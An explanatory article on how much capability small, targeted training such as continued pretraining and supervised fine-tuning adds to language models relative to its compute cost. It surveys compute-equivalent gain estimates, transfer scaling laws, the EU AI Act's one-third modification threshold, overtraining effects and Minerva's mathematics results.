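# How much capability small, targeted training adds to a language model, and what it costs

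## What targeted training is and how its compute is counted

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. The first stage of training usually takes by far the most computation and uses general text, much of it from the web. The developers, or anyone else with access to the model, can then train it further on a smaller set of material chosen for a purpose, such as mathematics papers, computer code, or a few thousand questions with good answers. This later training often takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in the first stage, and it can greatly improve the model on the chosen subject. How much it adds depends heavily on what you compare it with.

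### The stages of training

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical model has billions of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable.

Pretraining applies this procedure to general text, from hundreds of billions to tens of trillions of tokens. One item might be a sentence from a travel page: "The ferry to the island leaves at nine and takes forty minutes." The item is just text to continue, with no question or instruction. The resulting model is called the base model, and further training starts from it.

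Continued pretraining uses the same next-token procedure as pretraining, but on text from one domain, usually billions of tokens of it. A mathematics dataset, for instance, might include this line from a paper: "Let n be even. Then n = 2k for some integer k, so n² = 4k² is divisible by 4."

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of prompts and the responses the developer wants. The prompt might be "Sara has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many does she have now?" and the response "3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 5 = 31, so she has 31." Developers commonly compute the correction from the response tokens alone, so the model learns to answer such questions rather than write them. Datasets range from hundreds to millions of pairs.

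Targeted training means continued pretraining or supervised fine-tuning on data chosen for a domain or behaviour. It does not include reinforcement learning, which updates the model using scores for answers the model itself produces, although developers often run reinforcement learning straight after supervised fine-tuning.

Much of the evidence on mathematics and code comes from three benchmarks, that is, standard sets of test questions:

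- MATH contains problems from high-school mathematics competitions, each with a final answer that a program can check.
- GSM8K contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
- HumanEval contains 164 short Python programming tasks, and a solution passes if it runs correctly on the task's tests.

### Counting operations

Compute means the number of arithmetic operations that a training run performs, in floating-point operations (FLOP). A rule of thumb gives it from two numbers:

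operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for every token. The forward pass through the network takes 2, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the formula with worked examples. In one, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²² operations. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and it leaves out work that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. One can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of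 that speed actually achieved.

The compute share is the number of operations in targeted training divided by the number in the pretraining of the same base model. Since the model is the same, the 6 and the parameters cancel:

compute share ≈ tokens seen in targeted training ÷ tokens seen in pretraining

The number of tokens seen is the number of examples times their average length times the number of passes. Repeated passes count because a second pass over the same examples takes as much compute as the first.

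Pretraining a hypothetical model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, in four passes, processes 20 million tokens and takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 0.001% of the pretraining compute. Continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of mathematics would take 1%.

Real cases look similar. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated the share for a range of published systems. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI made in 2022 by training GPT-3 to follow instructions, they counted about 13,000 demonstrations of 2,048 tokens each, repeated over 16 passes. That makes 426 million tokens, or 0.14% of the 300 billion used in pretraining. The true share was probably lower, because 2,048 tokens was the most GPT-3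 could read at once. Microsoft made Orca by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model on explanations by the larger models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its six million examples of roughly 1,000 tokens, repeated over four passes, make 24 billion tokens, or 2.4% of the 1 trillion used in pretraining. Orca's fine-tuning compute can be counted both ways. The formula gives 1.9 × 10²¹ operations and the hardware hours give 2.2 × 10²¹, which is close enough for a quantity that people mostly quote to the nearest power of ten.

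A ratio of operations is a narrow measure of cost, however. It does not include:

- the collection and cleaning of data;
- human labour;
- failed runs;
- the compute of any model that wrote the data.

Labour can be the larger part of the cost. Davidson and colleagues surveyed cases including a verifier, a model that grades solutions to mathematics problems, which OpenAI trained on human judgements of some 800,000 single reasoning steps. They put its training compute at about 0.001% of pretraining compute, based on a guess at how many tokens GPT-4 saw in pretraining. Even at five seconds a judgement, the labelling would have taken more than 1,100 hours. Failed runs are harder to see from outside, because a team that tries twenty data mixes and publishes the best one normally reports only that run's compute. Orca's 2.4% excludes the compute used to train its two teachers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4,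 and to generate their explanations. The compute share is a fair guide to the remaining cost for someone who can download a finished dataset, but it can badly mislead someone who has to make the dataset first.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains are awkward to compare too. Ten points on MATH and ten points on a multiple-choice knowledge test are different achievements, and nothing in the scores themselves gives an exchange rate. Davidson and colleagues proposed pretraining compute as the common unit. Their compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the factor by which general pretraining compute would have to grow to give the same improvement on a benchmark. They define it in four steps for any "post-training enhancement", their term for a technique that improves a model after its initial training:

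1. Measure the score p of a model with training compute C and no enhancement. The developer should have divided C between model size and data as efficiently as possible, so that no smaller amount would reach p.
2. Measure the score p* of a model with the same training compute C and the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: the CEG is C′/C.

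In the paper's toy example, the enhanced model scores as well as a plain model trained with five times the compute, so the CEG is 5. The CEG doesn't count the compute used for the enhancement itself, which the compute share measures. If the enhancement were fine-tuning with a compute share of 1%, a model trained with 1.01 × C in total would match the score of a plain model trained with 5 × C on that benchmark.

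Step 3 is difficult because hardly anyone trains a second large model just to find C′. Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for published pairs in which a small enhanced model beats a larger plain model of the same family. The ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the CEG. Where they found no such pair, they could assume that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. In the published results for the verifier, 200 times more pretraining compute had raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%, while giving feedback on single reasoning steps instead of only on final answers added 8 points. Under this assumption, the CEG is 200^(8/20), or about 8.

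This arithmetic is very sensitive to the slope of the line. If the 200-fold increase had raised the score by 10 points instead of 20, the same 8-point gain would have given a CEG of 200^(8/10), or about 69. A high CEG can therefore mean that the enhancement works well, or only that more pretraining does little for that test. Davidson and colleagues warn of this, and they found some of their straight-line estimates for Minerva, Google's mathematics model, implausibly high.

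The definition of CEG assumes that the extra compute goes into training on more text of the general kind used in pretraining. A developer with five times the compute could use part of it to train on mathematics, and the plain model might then reach the same MATH score with far less extra compute. A CEG for training on mathematics therefore reflects the choice of subject as well as the efficiency of a small dataset.

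The other condition is that a gain in one domain is not a general gain. Toolformer, a 2023 model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat a model with 20 times its training compute on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. It did not improve significantly on translation, although one of its tools was a translation system. Twenty times more pretraining would probably have improved all of these skills and many others.

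### The 2023 estimates

Using only other groups' published results, Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the enhancements they surveyed had a CEG above 5, and some above 20. They also estimated that fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Epoch AI, a research institute that took part in the work, gives a typical CEG of between 5 and 30 in its summary, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*.

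These figures are not an average for targeted training, because the survey also covers ways of wording a prompt, programs that organise a model's work into steps, and methods for choosing among many candidate answers. Several of these involve no training. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, requires no compute in advance but uses up to ten times as much compute per answer. In the cases below, supervised fine-tuning produced the improvement, and the estimates are the survey's own.

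| Model | What the fine-tuning taught | Compute share | CEG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toolformer | Calling tools such as a calculator | about 0.1% | above 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; no clear gain on translation |
| WebGPT | Answering questions with a web browser | about 0.01% | about 13, compared with fine-tuning on an eighth of the data |
| InstructGPT (supervised stage only) | Following instructions | about 0.1% | above 30 on human preference, compared with a well-prompted GPT-3 |
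| GPT-Neo | Solving programming puzzles, from puzzles that models wrote | about 0.04% | above 22, compared with no fine-tuning for code |
| Orca | Imitating larger models' explanations | about 2.5% | about 10 on a range of benchmarks |

The last column mixes several baselines, so its rows can't be ranked against each other. Some entries also rest on guesses. Orca's 10 is based on its rough parity with ChatGPT, whose training compute OpenAI had not published. Davidson and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT used between 4 and 24 times as much training compute as Orca, and took the middle of that range. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on many standard language benchmarks, although it did well with human judges.

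Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but more in the whole set. That is reasonable for random errors, which tend to cancel across many estimates, but some of the errors they list consistently inflate the estimates. Researchers tend to publish benchmarks on which their method does well. Some of the large plain models had also been trained on too little data for their size, which makes scaling look less effective and the enhancement more effective. When Davidson and colleagues repeated their estimate for step-by-step prompting with a model family they expected to have less of this problem, the CEG was much lower. On the other hand, many of the figures are lower bounds. "Above 5" is best taken as a rough order of magnitude from 2023.

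### Why regulators care about the share

Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that the compute for GPT-4's pretraining cost around $50 million, which few organisations can afford. One per cent of that is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000, so universities, small companies and some individuals could afford to improve a very capable model, provided they can obtain its parameters or use a fine-tuning service. Davidson and colleagues conclude that rules that cover only large training runs would miss this activity. They recommend that developers test for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available, treat the result as a lower bound, and start protective measures some way below the level they consider dangerous. A developer that keeps the parameters private can also monitor how customers use and modify the model and cut off their access, but it loses this option once it publishes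 the parameters.

The EU's AI Act gives duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative criterion based on compute share. Under this criterion, the company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its *General FAQ* on the guidelines, the Commission says it expects most fine-tuning to stay below this threshold. If the company can neither learn nor estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model that the law classes as having systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ for any other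 model. If a company exceeds the threshold, its documentation needs to cover only the modification, but it also takes on the systemic-risk duties if the original model is in that category.

For ordinary models, the Commission counts as training compute only the operations that directly contribute to changing the parameters. The compute share is calculated in much the same way. For systemic-risk models, the Commission also counts the generation of synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps 10 must count all 100. It does not count failed experiments with synthetic data or the training of a teacher model.

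A third is far higher than the shares above. For the hypothetical model with 2 trillion pretraining tokens, it means about 670 billion tokens, more than 30,000 times what the 10,000-example dataset used. The most compute-intensive training in the 2023 survey, Minerva's, took roughly 10%. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking. It made the threshold relative because training on the same data takes more compute with a larger model, but it offers no measurement to support its expectation of a significant change at this level. It also calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities.

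The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The one-third line makes sense as a way to spare small firms paperwork, but if the 2023 estimates are even roughly right, it looks far too high as a test of whether a model has become much better at something in particular. The Commission justifies the systemic-risk duties above the line by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification. That seems to imply that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, which include nearly all the targeted training anyone has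 measured.

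## Scaling-law experiments on transfer from pretraining

The 2023 estimates compare finished models that different teams built for different purposes. Another way to measure what a small dataset adds is to train many similar models, varying the model size or the amount of data in steps, and fit an equation, called a scaling law, to the results. These experiments are much better controlled than the survey's comparisons, but nearly all of them measure loss rather than benchmark scores.

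Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 25% gives 1.39. A lower average loss on text the model has not trained on means better prediction, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model solves more problems. A model could lower its loss on Python code by learning how programmers usually lay out licence notices and import lines, and still be unable to write a working function.

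A small dataset can improve a pretrained model a lot because the model already knows most of what it would otherwise have to learn from that dataset. This reuse is usually called transfer. A model trained from scratch on a few thousand lines of Python has to learn from those lines alone that brackets close, that a name used once is likely to come back, and how the English words in comments and function names fit together. A model pretrained on general text has learned much of this, so it only needs to learn what is different about Python.

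### Effective data transferred

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer at OpenAI in units of data. They trained models of many sizes to predict Python code in three ways:

- from scratch, on Python only;
- on general text first, then on Python;
- on an equal mix of general text and code in other languages, such as C, Java and JavaScript, then on Python.

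They varied the amount of Python, trained each model until its loss on held-out Python stopped improving, and compared the curves. The effective data transferred, D_T, is the extra Python that a model of the same size trained from scratch would need to match the pretrained model after fine-tuning. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python in the fine-tuning data, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The other three values come from the fit. Dividing D_T by D_F gives a multiplier, roughly the number of characters of Python that each fine-tuning character is worth in a pretrained model. The last two columns below apply the formula to a model with 40 million parameters.

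| Pretraining data | k | α | β | Multiplier, 300,000 characters | Multiplier, 30 million characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 | about 470 | about 11 |
| Half text, half other code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 | about 1,800 | about 28 |

For a model pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^0.18 is about 9.7 and N^0.38 is about 774. Multiplying these by 19,000 gives a D_T of 142 million characters, or about 470 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues use the same case as an illustration, but read a multiplier of about 1,000 off the measured curves. The formula is a single fit across all their model and dataset sizes, so a factor-of-two difference at one point isn't alarming, but it means these multipliers are only accurate to an order of magnitude.

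The multiplier shrinks quickly as the dataset grows, because D_F^α rises much more slowly than D_F. With 100 times more Python, D_T increases only from 142 million to about 326 million characters, and the multiplier drops to 11. So a claim that pretraining makes data "hundreds of times more valuable" means little without the dataset size.

The multiplier measures what pretraining contributes rather than the gain from fine-tuning, and a pretrained model can predict some Python before any fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues approximate this starting point by setting D_F to a single character, which gives a D_T of about 15 million characters for the 40-million-parameter model. By this estimate, fine-tuning on 300,000 characters raised the model's effective Python data roughly tenfold, from 15 million to 142 million. A dataset 100 times larger would raise D_T by a factor of only 2.3. The tenfold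 figure is rough because it relies on extending the formula far below the smallest dataset in the experiments, but the pattern of a large early gain and slow growth afterwards follows directly from the small exponent.

Pretraining on other programming languages helped, though less than Hernandez and colleagues expected. With a Python dataset of one character, pretraining on the mixed data gave a D_T about 10 times as large as pretraining on plain text, and the advantage narrows as the Python dataset grows. The researchers interpret a smaller α as meaning that the pretraining data is closer to the target. The exponent for model size was the same for both kinds of pretraining. With text pretraining, making the model 10 times larger increased D_T about as much as collecting 100 times more Python.

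Web text contains some Python, which could have explained the result without any transfer from English. Before fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if they had been trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of their pretraining text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added a known 0.3% of Python to the pretraining data. If hidden Python had been the whole explanation, this should have doubled the effective Python data. The effective data instead grew to 4.5 times its previous amount, which suggests that any hidden Python made up less than 0.3% of the original text and that most of the effect was transfer.

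### When pretraining stops helping

The formula holds only when domain data is scarce relative to the size of the model. Hernandez and colleagues define D(N) as the amount of Python that takes a model with N parameters to 99% of the performance it would reach with unlimited Python. They count anything up to a tenth of D(N) as low data. Beyond that point the fit breaks down, especially for the models pretrained on the text and code mix. Larger models can make use of more data, so a dataset can count as low data for a large model but not for a small one.

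Pretraining could do harm when data was plentiful. On Python datasets above 100 million characters, models with about 1 million parameters reached a lower loss when trained from scratch, and the pretrained versions did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times D(N). Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that pretraining can leave a small model's parameters in a state from which it adapts poorly. They did not investigate whether better training settings would prevent it, and they say larger models might behave differently. OpenAI found that a pretrained start did not improve the final result for Codex, a much larger model trained on much more code. This is a milder outcome than ossification, but it fits the idea that pretraining matters less when domain data is abundant.

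Hernandez and colleagues also report that fine-tuned models use compute more efficiently than models trained from scratch on the same small dataset. This comparison leaves out the compute for pretraining, which is fair for someone who downloads an existing model but would mislead someone deciding whether to pretrain a model in order to write Python. The text corpus contained 24 billion characters, so one pass through it takes roughly 80,000 times as much compute as one pass through 300,000 characters of Python. Ten passes through the 142 million characters of Python that the pretraining replaced would take only about 6% as much compute as that one pass through the text. Pretraining is worthwhile when those 142 million characters don't exist or cost too much to collect, or when many different users can share the pretrained model.

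There are other reasons to apply the 2021 numbers with care. The training settings came from earlier work on general text, and training on the smallest datasets ended before the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, had finished its planned rise. The experiments also cover only one target, Python, and measure only next-token prediction, so they don't show whether the fine-tuned models could write working programs.

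### The transfer gap

The formula for D_T does not include the amount of pretraining, and it covers one pair of subjects. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, addressed both points with a law that Mikami and colleagues had proposed for image models:

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

Here L is the loss on the target text, p is the number of pretraining steps and f is the number of tokens in the fine-tuning dataset. The exponents α and β are different from those in the formula for D_T. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited data, because some of the text is unpredictable. As pretraining continues, A × p^−α shrinks towards zero and leaves only G inside the brackets. G is the transfer gap, the part of the loss that only more fine-tuning data can reduce.

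Barnett took 15 copies of Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, saved between about 0.5 billion and 300 billion tokens into pretraining. He fine-tuned each copy on ten different amounts of data from each of five datasets, for a total of 750 runs. The last column below shows, based on his fitted values, how much the loss of the fully pretrained model falls when the fine-tuning data grows from 10 to 1,100 tokens.

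| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | 95% interval | Predicted fall in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.570 | 2.34 to 3.05 | 0.87 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.95 to 1.98 | 0.47 |
| Enron company emails | 0.595 | 0.44 to 0.86 | 0.26 |
| House cat genome | 0.548 | 0.52 to 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.00 to 0.17 | 0.04 |

The encyclopedia consists of biographies from an invented world, which GPT-3.5 wrote from the output of a simulation program that kept the wars, famines and royal marriages consistent. General text can teach a model how biographies read but not that world's history, so the gap is large and a little fine-tuning data helps a lot. The mathematics papers were written after Pythia's pretraining data was collected, but they are similar to other mathematical writing, and pretraining alone brought the loss close to its floor. Extra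 money is therefore better spent on fine-tuning data for the encyclopedia and, over most of the range, on more pretraining for the mathematics papers.

The other rows don't support treating G as a distance between two kinds of text. A cat's genome is surely further from English prose than a statistics textbook is, yet its gap is less than half the textbook's. Barnett's explanation is that most of the genome looks random to the model, so it has a high floor (an E of 2.677) and there is little to learn from any source. The Enron emails were in Pythia's pretraining data, yet their gap is larger than that of the new mathematics papers. G may also be hard to separate from E. In tests on the encyclopedia, a version of the law without E predicted held-out runs just as well.

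The experiments show that the value of a small dataset depends strongly on the subject, and they used little compute, about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations in total. They are weak evidence about what happens with thousands of examples, because the largest fine-tuning dataset had 1,100 tokens, about two pages of text, while the 10,000-example dataset in the earlier calculation had 5 million. We can also infer little about problem solving from a small gap for mathematical prose. A model can be good at predicting the next word of a proof and still gain a lot from worked solutions that teach it to reach an answer.

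### Larger models and continued pretraining

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, worked with larger models and more realistic datasets. At Google, they pretrained models with 1 to 16 billion parameters on pairs of languages and fine-tuned them for translation and summarization, with between 8,000 and 25 million examples. Their law is

L = A ÷ (X^α × D_f^β) + E

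where D_f is the amount of fine-tuning data and X is one other quantity, such as model size or the amount of pretraining data. They measured L as perplexity, which rises and falls with loss. Because the terms multiply, doubling the fine-tuning data removes the same percentage of the error above the floor E whatever the size of the model. The table gives these percentages, calculated from the fitted exponents, for fine-tuning that updates every parameter.

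| Task | Doubling model size | Doubling pretraining data | Doubling fine-tuning data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–German translation | 30% | 14% | 10% |
| English–Chinese translation | 21% | 11% | 9% |
| Summarization in four languages | 15% | 7% | 6% |

Doubling the model's size therefore helped as much as multiplying the fine-tuning data by 5 to 11, depending on the task. In the formula for D_T, doubling model size similarly has about the same effect as using four times as much Python data. Both results suggest that a small dataset achieves more in a larger model, which favors anyone who can start from a large open model, since making up for a smaller one would take several times as much data.

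The comparison with pretraining data is less reliable. To represent models with less pretraining, Zhang and colleagues used checkpoints saved partway through pretraining their 1-billion-parameter model, which they acknowledge is not ideal. Such checkpoints are usually somewhat worse than a model whose training schedule was planned to end at that point. The evidence that the terms multiply is also weak. A version of the law that adds them predicted held-out results about as well overall, and slightly better for summarization. Predictions for the 16-billion-parameter English–Chinese model were poor, which the researchers attribute to too few data points and problems during that model's pretraining.

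They also tested cheaper methods that leave the original parameters alone and train a small number of new ones. LoRA, for example, adds small trainable matrices to the existing layers. These methods did relatively well with a few thousand examples, but updating every parameter worked better with millions. Giving LoRA more parameters to train made almost no difference. The cheaper methods also better preserved the model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Full fine-tuning usually weakened that ability, often more so with more fine-tuning data, and the translation score alone would not show the loss.

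Zhang and colleagues took the unusual step of checking perplexity against output quality, using automatic scores for translations and summaries. In most settings the two were closely correlated, at stronger than −0.8 (negative because low perplexity goes with high quality). For fully fine-tuned English–German models of different sizes, however, the correlation was only −0.18. Model size seemed to matter most in this setting in the table, so the larger models' lower perplexity may have brought little improvement in translation.

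Continued pretraining raises a question that small fine-tuning datasets mostly don't: how much general text to mix in so that the model keeps its other abilities. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, fitted a law with the mix as a variable:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B × r^η ÷ D^β + C ÷ (r + ε)^γ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in continued pretraining, and r is the proportion of those tokens that comes from the domain. The remaining letters are fitted constants, and ε keeps the last term finite when r is zero. The researchers also fitted the law separately to the loss on general text, with r as the proportion of general text. The experiments used Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters, nine mixes of domain and general text, and up to 26 billion tokens in each of six domains: code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine.

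The law can replace a search for the best data mix. In one test, Que and colleagues wanted to train the 1.8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens and make it as good at chemistry as possible, while letting the loss on general text rise by no more than 3%. The law gave a mix with 92.4% chemistry. When they trained on it, the general loss rose from 2.860 to 2.945, just inside the limit, and the general and chemistry losses were both within about 0.001 of the predictions. In another test, they had only 5 billion tokens of music data. A mix with about a quarter general text gave a lower loss on music than mixes with a larger share of music, although the differences were around 1%.

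For this comparison, the most important result is that the trade-off can be measured. When the total amount of training is fixed, more domain text lowers the domain loss and raises the general loss. The law doesn't translate either change into test scores, so we can't tell from it whether a 3% rise in general loss would be harmless or would noticeably damage, say, the model's ability to follow instructions. It is also based on one family of models, and most of the constants need refitting for a new one.

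Ponnock (2025), in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, found hardly any decline in performance on general text at a smaller scale. He continued the pretraining of Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 400 million tokens of American companies' filings with the financial regulator. If the original pretraining used at least a trillion tokens, as is normal for general models, the added training took at most 0.04% as much compute. Each run took less than ten hours on one chip. Loss on held-out filings fell most over the first 200 million tokens and began to level off at around 250 million. Loss on Wikipedia text stayed within about 0.01 of where it started.

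The fitted curves are shallow, and Ponnock plausibly attributes this to the repetitive language of financial filings, which a model can learn quickly. His low, constant learning rate could also explain it, because small updates would limit both what the models learned about finance and what they forgot. The models may also have seen many similar filings in pretraining. He estimates that models with 32 or 70 billion parameters would need several billion tokens for a comparable improvement, but he extrapolates from just two small models. The experiment shows that a 0.04% share is enough to lower the loss on a familiar kind of text without visible damage. It doesn't show whether the models became more useful to an analyst, because he ran no tests of financial tasks; he names such tests as the next step.

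### Long pretraining and later fine-tuning

All these laws predict that more pretraining helps, or at worst stops helping, but they mostly come from models with short pretraining by current standards. According to a common guideline from 2022, about 20 tokens per parameter makes the most efficient use of training compute. Developers now go far beyond that, because a small model with long pretraining is cheap to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

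Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a case where more pretraining made a model worse after fine-tuning. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning on a set of dialogues from Anthropic, the copy with 3 trillion pretraining tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the copy with 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a copy with half as much pretraining. These are task scores, so the decline is not just an artifact of measuring loss.

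When the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer questions about images, however, its scores on images continued to improve with more pretraining, while some of its scores on text fell. They did not see the decline in models with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that doesn't settle whether larger models are immune. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for a 7-billion-parameter model. If this ratio is what matters, the decline would begin at about 17 trillion tokens in the larger model, but one small model is not a reliable basis for that estimate.

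The copies of OLMo-1B came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the number of tokens. To remove this complication, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own very small models (15 to 90 million parameters) and let each one complete its learning-rate schedule. They then added random noise to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the same amount of noise raised its loss on general text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate also raised this loss more in models that had trained longer. The benefits of longer pretraining outweigh this growing fragility only up to a certain amount of training.

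In these experiments the parameters change easily enough, but each change destroys more of what the model had learned. This is almost the opposite of ossification, which suggests that parameters have become hard to change usefully, though both make pretraining look harmful.

A simplified mathematical model suggests why. In it, a two-layer network without the nonlinear steps of a real one learns the patterns in its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Each pattern reduces the loss but is also one more thing that later changes can disturb. Learning the next pattern starts to hurt the disturbed model once the pattern's strength σ is smaller than 2dγ², where d is the width of the network and γ is the size of the random noise. By that point the network has learned everything important and is adding fine details that don't survive the noise. The analysis also covers fine-tuning on a sufficiently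 different task, though a real language model may not behave like this.

A developer can reduce the damage with a lower learning rate, but the model then learns less from the new data. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each fine-tuning task, very long pretraining worsened results on the task itself in only two of six cases, both classification tasks. On school mathematics problems and Python code, the damage showed up only in the loss on general text. This finding is more relevant to targeted training, because it suggests that long pretraining increases the side effects of specialization more than it reduces gains in the chosen subject, at least in models this small. Mixing domain data into pretraining avoids a sudden change in the data at the end, which is one reason for the separate experiments on timing.

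Later work suggests that performance after fine-tuning depends on weight decay during pretraining, as well as on how long pretraining lasts. Weight decay pulls the parameters slightly towards zero during training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers pretrained nine OLMo-2 models with about 1 billion parameters, using three levels of weight decay and three learning rates, and fine-tuned each on six datasets of step-by-step reasoning. At every learning rate, stronger weight decay in pretraining gave better performance after fine-tuning. The model that performed best after pretraining was not always the best after fine-tuning, so a developer who picks a base model by its loss alone may not get the one that performs best after fine-tuning.

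The data a model was trained on most recently can also affect how well it learns something new. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained models with 5 to 27 million parameters on one language after another and tested how well they could then learn Vietnamese. The preceding language affected the results so much that it obscured the slower loss of learning ability the study was meant to measure, and the researchers had to average out its effect. English was the best preparation at all three model sizes compared. Models this small can't establish what happens in models a thousand times larger, but they do show how easy it is to mistake the effect of the last dataset for an effect of longer training.

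## Minerva and later models trained further on mathematics

Most scaling-law experiments measure only how well a model predicts text, but Google's Minerva shows that continued pretraining on mathematics can also improve problem solving. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues trained three of Google's general PaLM models further on mathematical text and raised their MATH scores by 13 to 25 percentage points. The compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues derived from these scores are much less certain than the scores.

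### Minerva's data and results

The mathematical data came to 38.5 billion tokens. About 21 billion were from arXiv, a public server for research papers, and 17.5 billion were from web pages with mathematical content. Ordinary cleaning of web text often removes the symbols and formatting that give a formula its meaning, so a page about E = mc² may end up in the training data without the equation. Lewkowycz and colleagues looked for the markup that websites use to display mathematics and kept the formulas as text, in LaTeX (the notation mathematicians use to type them) or something similar. They kept 1.2 million of 2 million arXiv papers, dropping very long ones and cutting out bibliographies and appendices.

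The training mix was 47.5% papers, 47.5% web pages and 5% general text from PaLM's original data. PaLM's pretraining had included neither of the two mathematical datasets.

The researchers tested the models on MATH, GSM8K, OCWCourses and MMLU-STEM. OCWCourses contains 272 undergraduate problems from MIT course materials, in subjects such as astronomy and solid-state chemistry. MMLU-STEM is the science and mathematics part of a broad multiple-choice test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after further training, when the model writes a single solution to each problem without a calculator.

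| Parameters | MATH | OCWCourses | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 1.5 → 14.1 | 1.5 → 7.7 | 4.1 → 16.2 | 22.0 → 35.6 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 → 27.6 | 5.9 → 12.9 | 33.0 → 52.4 | 39.1 → 53.9 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 → 33.6 | 7.1 → 17.6 | 56.5 → 58.8 | 58.7 → 63.9 |

Taking the most common answer among 64 solutions raises the largest model's MATH score to 50.3%, but that gain comes from extra computation per question, not from the training.

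The largest model improved greatly on MATH but only slightly on GSM8K. GSM8K problems use everyday English and simple numbers, so PaLM 540B had probably learned most of what they require from general text. MATH and OCWCourses rely on notation that may have been mostly stripped from PaLM's pretraining data. The largest model also had the least further training for its size, which could have limited its gains.

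Some MATH problems are available on the web, so a model might simply remember the answers. To test this, Lewkowycz and colleagues took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model got right with the most agreement among its solutions, and searched the web-page data for similar passages. None of the 250 closest matches contained the test questions. They then changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems, and the model was not clearly more accurate on the original versions. The samples are small, but both results count against memorisation as the main explanation. They also checked solutions by hand and estimated that 8% of the model's correct answers rested on wrong or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% for the hardest problems.

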